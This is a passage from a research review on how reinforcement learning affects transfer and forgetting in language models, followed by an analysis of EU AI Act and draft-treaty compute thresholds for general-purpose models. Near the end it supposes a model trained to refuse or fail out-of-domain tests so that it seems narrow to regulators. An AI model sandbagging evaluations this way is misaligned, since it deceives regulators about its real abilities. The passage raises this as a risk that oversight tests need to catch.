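Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Without it, the rewards should cancel out, because GRPO is as likely to raise the probability of a given answer as to lower it. With a 20% clipping range, a token with an old probability of 0.9 would have to pass 1.08 before clipping blocked further increases, which is impossible. If its probability falls below 0.72, however, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which reinforces the model's existing behavior.

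One such habit was writing Python while working on a problem, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 without any training.

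The effect was much weaker on OLMo2 and Llama models, which mostly gained little from these substitute rewards or got worse. It was also weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage.

The drop on newer problems suggests that Qwen had seen the older ones in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, both scored zero.

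They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for these models, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole effect. Long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the habits that random rewards amplify may not help with them.

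Prompt format matters here too, since the untrained Qwen model scored about as well on MATH-500 without the chat template as the trained ones. In an essay questioning the starting scores in several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement should at least improve scores more than putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

Later work has not settled the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by examining changes inside the model, but it treats every question the model newly gets right as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The paper takes its training problems to be absent from Qwen's pretraining, but the test problems could still have leaked.

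*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, leaves the question open and notes reports of gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) described training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt can therefore draw out useful behaviour even when neither the question nor the reward contains anything to learn.

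Given these results, gains on older mathematics tests are weak evidence that science training carries over to mathematics in Qwen models. This includes the MATH500 gain that Prabhudesai and colleagues report for their simulator-trained 32B model.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem, repeated to fill every batch. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. This suggests that the content of the questions is not the main cause of the gain, because learning from content should require many questions.

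Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it, and the dataset's answer is slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). The score still reached 64.4 when the required answer was changed to 929725, which left the model essentially no chance of a reward. It reached 63.4 with no reward and only a term that encourages varied output.

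Most of this gain comes from format correction. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues attribute 8.6 of the 37.6 points to something other than format correction. They also found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set.

Training on the one geometry problem even raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2. If one geometry problem can add about eight points in science, a similar rise in mathematics after chemistry training would be weak evidence that the chemistry content caused it.

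The training data mattered more for a model that had already learned to reason at length. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on one problem raised its average mathematics score by 6.9 points, much less than training on the full set did. Shao and colleagues also found that single-problem training often failed on models outside the Qwen family.

### Which science results have a comparison run

Two of the studies, *Where and What to Reward?* and Guru, compare training on science with training on something else and test both models outside science. However, the STEM questions in *Where and What to Reward?* include some from other fields.

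In Guru, training on science raised the mathematics score only 3.1 points more than training on program prediction did, and it raised the coding score less than training on any other outside subject did. Neither study gives much reason to think that scientific content has a special benefit in other domains.

The physics simulator study includes a comparison run trained on mathematics, but reports its results only on physics tests, so the comparison can't explain any transfer beyond physics. P1 and P1-VL are some of the best evidence of transfer from science, but neither has a comparison run. Training P1's 30-billion-parameter starting model on equally hard logic puzzles, with the same token limits, would test whether practice at longer answers explains P1's gains.

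The chemistry, materials and biology studies have no established gain outside science for a comparison run to explain.

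## Why a way of reasoning carries over to some tasks and not others

Format changes and practice at longer answers explain part of the gains outside the training subject, but they don't explain why a single training run helps with some tasks and harms others. Mathematics training, for example, made Qwen3-14B-Base better at coding and worse at calling software tools. Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley, who ran that experiment, theorise that reinforcement makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training, which helps on tasks where those strategies also work and hurts on tasks that need others.

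### Picking a strategy, then carrying it out

The theory splits each answer into two steps. Given a question *x*, the model first picks a strategy *z*, such as checking every case or simplifying the algebra, and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Training raises the probability of strategies that lead to correct answers. How far the change spreads to a new question depends on the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two questions. The overlap is 1 if the representations are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. With one training question, the new probability of each strategy is proportional to

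starting probability × (growth factor on the training question)^overlap

Suppose a model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, on both a training question and a new one. A and B solve the training question, and C doesn't. Partway through training, the probabilities on the training question are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, so A and B have changed by a factor of 1.2 and C by a factor of 0.2. If the new question has an overlap of 0.5, its factors are the square roots of these, about 1.10 and 0.45. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities on the new question become 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09.

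If training continues to its limit, only the favoured strategies survive. These are the ones with the most support from the training questions, counting each question in proportion to its overlap. The chance of picking a valid strategy, meaning one that can solve the new question, is then

P(valid after training) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability. With A and B favoured, the bottom of the fraction is 0.8:

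| The new task needs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Strategy B | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Strategy C | 0.20 | 0 |

The same training run therefore improves performance on two tasks and ruins it on a third, even if the model gets no better or worse at carrying out any of the strategies.

In this theory, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) harms transfer more than reinforcement learning does because it reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher solved every training problem with A, success on a task needing B would fall from 0.30 to 0, even though B also solves the training problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why solutions written by a Qwen model harmed Gemma more than they harmed another Qwen model. The Qwen student may already have tended to use strategies like its teacher's.

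### What the formula assumes

The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so training can't add new ones. It also assumes that the representation of each question stays fixed and that the training questions don't overlap, although a weaker condition than non-overlap would be enough. The model must be able to learn every training problem, and training must run until nothing changes, with a KL penalty just above zero.

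Without that tiny KL penalty, of the strategies that work, only the one that was most likely at the start would remain. In the example, that is A, so the score on a task needing B would fall to 0 instead of rising to 0.375. Huan and colleagues used no KL penalty in their mathematics run, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

Predicting scores also requires assuming that practicing a strategy on the training questions doesn't make the model better at carrying it out on new ones. This assumption leaves out an ordinary kind of transfer. For example, training on physics problems might make a model's algebra more accurate, which would help in mathematics without any change of strategy.

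The theory's main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues do not estimate how much real tasks overlap. The theory can explain a gain or a loss once the scores are known, but it can't yet predict whether chemistry training will help with programming.

### Strategies before and after training

To test whether strategies shift, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base with its mathematics-trained version on 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding. Each model answered every question 16 times. A language model described the strategy in each answer, then grouped matching strategies without seeing which of the two models had written each answer. A second language model checked the labels.

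After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a drop on all six tests. In one coding problem, the program had to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. In 16 attempts, the starting model used a binary search eight times, compared every pair six times, and sorted positions by value twice. The trained model used the binary search in all 16 attempts.

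However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding problem, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search.

This doesn't show that training created those strategies, because 16 samples miss many rare ones. A strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in any of them. A second batch of 16 answers from the starting model would show how many strategies missing from the first batch turn up by chance alone.

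The analysis supports the idea that reinforcement concentrates a model on fewer strategies. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because Qwen's score rose on all six tests that supplied the questions. Looking for lost strategies on tasks where the model got worse, such as tool use, would be a better check.

### New ability, or old ability used more often?

Under the strategy theory, a model can improve at an unfamiliar task without learning anything new. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ever teaches a model anything new. Much of the argument concerns Pass@N, the share of problems solved within *N* attempts.

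Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. Suppose a starting model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

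In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more mathematics, coding and image problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate at 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's.

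To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also already assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning. The researchers concluded that current RLVR makes existing reasoning more reliable and often narrows its range, whereas SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can add reasoning the model didn't have.

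One reply is that the training runs were too short. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning increases the number of problems a model can solve, even when it gets many attempts at each one. The gains were generally largest where the starting model solved few problems.

Cheng and colleagues' own measurements, with 1,024 attempts per problem, contain examples of both outcomes after mathematics training. The scores are percentages:

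| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

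They also ran GPQA-Diamond, but Pass@N means little on a multiple-choice test, as with PertMind's three-way questions.

The changes on AIME are too small to support a conclusion. Each competition has 30 problems, and after training, Qwen solved two fewer on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. For three of these four problems, the model that solved the problem did so in only one to three of 1,024 attempts. The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. On AIME 2024, trained Qwen led by 78.9 to 75.9 at 256 attempts and fell behind only at 1,024.

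BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives much stronger evidence of wider coverage. After training, Gemma solved 14 tasks that it had never solved before. It also still solved the 16 it could solve before, though less reliably. On one task, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. In a pair of answers to that task, the starting and trained models both used the required format, but only the trained model's plan delivered all the boxes.

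Even then, reinforcement may have amplified a very rare success rather than created a new strategy, because the starting model's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,024 failures. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems with success rates near 1 in 1,024. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, while Pass@1 rises by only about one percentage point.

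The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a task once in 100,000 attempts has, in principle, a strategy for it, but a user would almost never see it succeed. For practical purposes, a model whose success rate rises from at most 0.3% to 73% has gained a new ability, whatever happened inside it.

Training can also make a model worse at some problems. When Cheng and colleagues added coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its average coding score rose, but the trained model never solved one problem that the starting model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of the starting model's solutions was fast because it sorted the numbers first. Every program the trained model wrote exceeded the time limit.

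### From puzzles to mathematics

If strategies carry over, a model trained on puzzles should get better at mathematics wherever the two need similar reasoning. Maniparambil and colleagues tested this with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. They trained it further on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as connecting islands with bridges, and on no mathematics problems.

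The starting model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement alone would have had little to reward. The researchers first gave it SFT on correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then used GSPO, the relative of GRPO from the physics simulator study, in two versions. One rewarded only progress on the puzzle, and the other added a bonus for correct solutions that the SFT model would have found surprising. The scores are percentages:

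| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After puzzle SFT | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After SFT and reinforcement | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| After SFT and reinforcement with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Puzzle training clearly helped with mathematics, but most of the gain on AIME 2025 came from SFT, which added 17.6 points to Pass@1. Plain reinforcement added another 2.6. The model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from pretraining and instruction tuning. Its reasoning also grew from about three distinct steps per answer to about 20 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult olympiad problems. SFT on long solutions to almost any kind of problem might have had a similar effect.

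This result fits poorly with the view that SFT harms other abilities and reinforcement improves them. SFT on data from another model, in another subject, still raised mathematics scores sharply. As in the earlier experiments, a model that had not yet learned to reason at length gained a lot from learning to do so.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each step of the model's reasoning. On OlymMATH-Hard, plain reinforcement made the model better at carrying one approach through and less likely to try another. Calculation steps per answer rose from 4.6 to 8.1 and checking steps from 4.0 to 5.6, while tentative guesses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08.

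The researchers suggest that guessing and backtracking stopped helping once the model could usually find the right approach to a puzzle at once. Hard mathematics is different because the first approach often fails. This explanation fits the Berkeley finding that reinforcement reduces the variety of strategies. It also gives a reason for uneven transfer, since a habit that brings little reward during training can disappear even if another task needs it. In ether0, checking and backtracking became more common mainly on the chemistry tasks where they helped the model get rewards.

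The bonus was meant to protect these habits, and it partly restored them, but there is only weak evidence that this caused the higher score. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the plain version missed but failed on nine that the plain version solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the bonus model's 24 correct answers to those 16 problems, only three contained the patterns of guessing and backtracking the researchers were looking for. The researchers also reported mathematics scores from the point in training where the bonus model did best at mathematics, which favours that model.

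Maniparambil and colleagues describe the gain at 32 attempts as a higher ceiling on what the model can do. Thirty-two attempts are too few to find a ceiling, because the ranking can change even after 256, as it did on AIME 2024, where Qwen led at 256 attempts but trailed at 1,024. Their result is good evidence of transfer from puzzles to mathematics, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

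### Why some training causes more forgetting

Transfer depends on which strategies a task needs, but forgetting may depend simply on how much training changes the model's outputs on the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets more the further its output probabilities on that task move from those of the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

Take the three strategies again, starting at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with A and B both correct. Two trained models could each be right 96% of the time:

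| Probabilities of A, B and C | Chance of a correct strategy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The divergence here is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the strategies, where p is a strategy's starting probability and q is its new one. The first model has kept the starting balance between A and B, while the second almost never uses B. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the second will usually have lost more of its earlier abilities, even though both do equally well on the new task.

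Reinforcement tends towards the first kind of solution because the model learns from its own answers. The model already produces both A and B, and both earn rewards. SFT pushes the model towards the teacher's answers, which may all use A. The paper's title refers to reinforcement's tendency to pick a working solution close to the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some models using GRPO with no KL penalty and others using SFT, with dozens of settings. They measured how much each model's scores fell on tests of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO at the same level of success on the new task. Because they varied the training settings, this comparison is fairer than one between single runs with very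 different learning rates.

In the chemistry run, the model's performance on the other tests stayed nearly the same as reinforcement improved its chemistry, so the training did little harm there but brought no visible general benefit. The researchers plot one combined score for those tests, so small gains and losses could have cancelled out.

Testing KL divergence as a predictor required many training runs, so the test used a very small network that classifies images. The network had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then retrained to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could succeed in many ways. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

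Two further experiments suggest that this is more than a coincidence. For the small network, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them for SFT, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement. In the chemistry task, they trained the language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. It kept its old abilities about as well as with GRPO, so the benefit came from using the model's own answers rather than from penalising mistakes.

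KL divergence predicts how much a model will forget, but not which abilities it will lose. A model could lose its coding ability or its polite tone at the same divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on a new task damages old abilities, or whether divergence also predicts forgetting in the largest models.

### Changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues made similar measurements on their mathematics-trained Qwen models. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after RLVR and 0.372 after SFT on solutions without long deliberation. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. RLVR therefore hardly changed how the model responded to ordinary instructions, which fits its stable IFEval score.

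For each token a trained model wrote, they also checked how high the starting model would have ranked it among the possible next tokens. The average shift was 0.98 places for RLVR and 10.6 for the same SFT model. When asked to write the resignation email, the RLVR model shifted only 14 tokens, several of them relevant to the request. The SFT model that had learned to deliberate shifted 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The counts exaggerate the difference because the SFT model's answer was much longer, but they do show that it carried a habit from mathematics into a task where the habit was not useful.

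A third measurement is less convincing. Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, by reducing them to two dimensions and measuring how far their average position had moved:

| Model | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
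| SFT (think) | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT (no-think) | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

The RLVR model's activations shift the least in every group of tasks, as Huan and colleagues emphasise. But on non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model with thinking shifted almost no further than the RLVR model and scored 32 points lower. The no-think model shifted three times as far and lost less. Changes in what a model writes predict forgetting better than changes in activations, which explained only about half of the variation in forgetting even in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network.

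### How ether0's losses fit

SFT may have contributed to ether0's loss of conversational ability, especially in the first of its two rounds. That round used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a different model, so it probably moved ether0 a long way from its starting point. The second round used answers from specialist models descended from ether0's own first stage. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement caused no more forgetting than reinforcement itself, so the second round may have added less to the loss.

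The difficulty of the chemistry also matters. Reinforcement may find a solution close to the starting model, but for a hard task even the closest solution can be far away. If a model starts with a probability *p* of success, making it always succeed requires a KL divergence of at least −ln *p*. (This is the divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the starting one, which was nearly as good a predictor in the small network.) The minimum is 0.22 for a task the model already solves 80% of the time and 6.9 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

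Many of ether0's tasks were closer to the second kind, since even DeepSeek-R1 rarely got them right. P1's starting models could already solve many olympiad physics problems, which may help explain why P1 lost so much less of its earlier abilities.

The strategy theory suggests that training ether0 with a fixed answer layout would also make other ways of responding rarer, including many that a chatbot needs, because they never earned a reward. This would happen wherever an ordinary request resembled a training question closely enough.

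These explanations are plausible, but nobody has separated them. Measuring the KL divergence on chemistry questions after each training stage would help show how far SFT and reinforcement are each responsible.

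## What a scientific label says about a model's generality

A label such as "chemistry model" can describe the data in a model's last training run, the work its developers intend it for, or the range of things it can do. For most scientific language models, the label describes the data and the intended work. It doesn't reliably indicate the range of what they can do, because developers usually build them from general models that could already do many other things.

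The larger version of P1, for example, gets its scientific label from its physics training, but it is still good at programming because its starting model was.

A scientific model can therefore be general because it kept abilities it had before its science training, even if that training did not transfer to other domains. It is unclear how general ether0 is, because it lost the ability to chat and its developers published no scores for mathematics or programming.

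A scientific label is more informative when developers train a network from scratch on one kind of data. The Molecular Transformer learned from chemical reactions alone, so it had no earlier knowledge of law or programming to retain.

### How the European Union defines a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

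The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition by starting from computing power and type of output, because the Commission considers it unfeasible to list every relevant ability. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

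What a model can actually do can override this presumption in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

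The Commission's examples of narrow models include a scientific one, a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems that doesn't generate language. P1 and ether0 both generate language and started from general language models. None of the Commission's examples of narrow models is a general language model retrained for a science.

The threshold is low enough to include many small models. The guidelines' eight reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with enough computing power to meet the threshold.

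An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it partly because universities and non-profit groups had built several of the smaller reference models only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, so the computing threshold is based partly on a judgement about models' purpose.

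### What the research exemptions cover

The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exemption depends on a model's stage of development, not its subject, so it can cover a company's unreleased chatbot but not a chemistry model already on sale. Uploading a model to a public repository can also count as placing it on the market.

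A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because the exemption depends on purpose, a model built only for researchers could qualify even if it was also excellent at programming. A narrow chemistry model sold to factories for quality control might not qualify.

### Who is responsible for a retrained model

The Commission treats a company that retrains another's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk change significantly. The usual sign of such a change is that the retraining took more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A company that counts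 as the provider has duties only for the changes it made.

The Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Mistral had trained ether0 itself, its existing duties would have covered the chemistry training. The duties for the same weights can therefore differ depending on who trained them.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

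The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10²³. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits on ability, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

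The lower limit on further training partly addresses the ability a model keeps from its earlier training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had openly released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. People could still give such a model a small amount of chemistry training, and it could keep most of its general ability.

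The draft also makes exceptions based on purpose. An international technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Research on specific applications, including drug discovery and materials science, would remain legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That condition concerns ability, but the draft doesn't say how to test whether research meets it.

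The condition would be hard to apply because training methods can spread between subjects even when a model's abilities don't. Researchers introduced GRPO for mathematics and then used it to train models in chemistry and biology. A better training algorithm developed for a narrow chemistry model might also make general models more capable. The draft would place restrictions on major improvements to general-purpose training methods, so officials would have to decide when a method developed for chemistry counts as general-purpose.

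The European and MIRI texts therefore rely on several different criteria:

| Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| EU presumption that a model is general-purpose | Computing power and type of output |
| EU exceptions to that presumption | Ability |
| EU exemption for models not yet on the market | Stage of development |
| EU exemption for scientific research | Purpose |
| MIRI limits on training runs | Computing power |
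| MIRI exceptions for uses such as medicine | Purpose and expected safety |
| MIRI permission for application-specific research | Purpose and effect on general ability |

### Estimating the computing power behind ether0

ether0's final training stage shows how much depends on the method of counting. Narayanan and colleagues used 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four days. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Four days is 345,600 seconds, so the maximum is

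384 × 989 × 10¹² × 345,600 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

Large training runs are commonly assumed to reach 30% to 40% of that maximum, in which case the final stage would have taken between 3.9 × 10²² and 5.3 × 10²² operations.

A count based on the model's answers gives a much lower figure. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from it. ether0 has 24 billion parameters and wrote about 1.3 million answers in this stage. Suppose each was 8,192 tokens long, which was the limit for DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations before the developers shortened them. The total is then

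1.3 million × 8,192 × 24 billion × 8 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a twentieth of the estimate based on the chips, even though ether0's answers were probably much shorter than 8,192 tokens. The count leaves out some work, such as computing the KL penalty, but not enough to explain the gap. The estimates probably differ because the chips ran far below 30% of their maximum. Generating answers one token at a time leaves much of the chips' capacity unused, and Narayanan and colleagues found in early experiments with long answers that generation took up most of the training time.

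The Commission's guidelines include both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating computing power. For ether0's final stage, the two can fall on opposite sides of a limit:

| Limit | Operations | Estimate from chips | Estimate from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, approval and monitoring | 10²² | Above | Below |
| EU, retraining when the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | Above | Below |
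| MIRI, ban on further training | 10²³ | Below | Below |

Neither estimate includes the earlier specialist runs, which used 24 to 72 H100s each.

The starting model's pretraining probably used much more computing power. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining a 24-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens. Mistral Small would have passed the EU's general-purpose threshold after about 0.7 trillion tokens, and developers commonly train models of this size on several trillion. Even on the higher estimate, ether0's final stage would exceed a third of the original computing power only if Mistral had used less than about 1.1 trillion tokens.

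A threshold on total computing power would therefore cover ether0, whatever its developers call it, because the total includes the training of its general starting model, but a threshold on the chemistry training alone probably would not. Neither threshold measures how much general ability survived the chemistry training, since a run that preserves a model's ability to program can use as much computing power as one that destroys it.

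A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a run just below the threshold will produce a more capable model every year, so their draft restricts research on training methods as well as the size of runs.

### A practical test for one model

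Measuring ability directly would avoid some of these problems. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examine quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence as ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose. For a scientific model, evaluators could measure how many unrelated tasks it can do, how well it does them and how easily it adapts.

Evaluators would give the scientific model and its starting model the same tasks, such as fixing software, planning a schedule, reading a contract and holding a conversation. Both models need the same token limit and a scoring program that can read their answers. The scientific model's scores show how general it is now, and the differences from the starting model's scores show what changed during training.

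Evaluators would also train a second copy of the starting model on non-science data for the same amount of time, to check whether any gain depends on the science. A regulator who only needs to know whether the finished model is general can skip this comparison. It helps predict whether more science training would make the model more general.

Evaluators would then retrain the scientific model briefly on ordinary conversations that contain no code and repeat the tests. ether0 learned to answer in a fixed layout, so it could fail a programming test because it no longer follows the instructions, even if it can still program. The retraining might restore its ability to follow instructions, but it can't teach it much programming.

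Suppose the starting model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks and the chemistry model solves 20%. If the chemistry model reaches 65% after retraining on a few hundred conversations, most of its programming ability survived. If it reaches only 22%, the ability may be gone or the retraining may not have brought it out, so a low score is weaker evidence of loss than a high score is of survival.

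The starting model needs the same retraining as a control, because the conversations can change scores. SFT on 5,000 conversations sharply lowered the mathematics score of the Qwen model that Yin and colleagues trained. Conversations written by the starting model might reduce this damage, since models tend to forget less when they learn from answers close to their own.

A recovery would be more convincing if the change that produced it were kept small. If an adjustment as small as the compressed training runs of Zhu and colleagues restored a chemistry model's ability to program, nearly all of that ability must already have been in the model.

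### Should regulators rely on such tests?

The main argument for these tests is that they measure generality, which is central to the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. They work whatever a developer calls its model, and the basic scores don't require knowledge of the training data. They could also distinguish P1 from a model that has lost its abilities outside physics, which a compute threshold can't do. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in future.

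However, the results are available only after training, so they can't be used to decide whether a run may begin. Computing power is easier to estimate in advance. The Commission also wants criteria that small companies can check easily, but a comparison run could cost as much as the training it is meant to explain.

No set of tasks can cover everything a model might do. Good results on many unrelated tasks are strong evidence that a model is general, but poor results on the same tasks don't prove that it is narrow. A model can also score poorly on a task it is able to do because the scoring program can't read its answer.

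A developer seeking lighter rules could also train a model to refuse or fail tasks outside its subject. Retraining on dialogue might expose this, but it requires access to the weights, which many companies keep private. Regulators would need to set the amount of retraining in advance, because a large model can learn many new tasks with enough examples.

Because of these problems, tests are a poor replacement for compute thresholds, but they are a good way to check a developer's claim that a particular model is narrow. The developer should have to provide the evidence. The European Commission already takes this approach with the most advanced models. A company that disputes the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities must show why the presumption doesn't apply.
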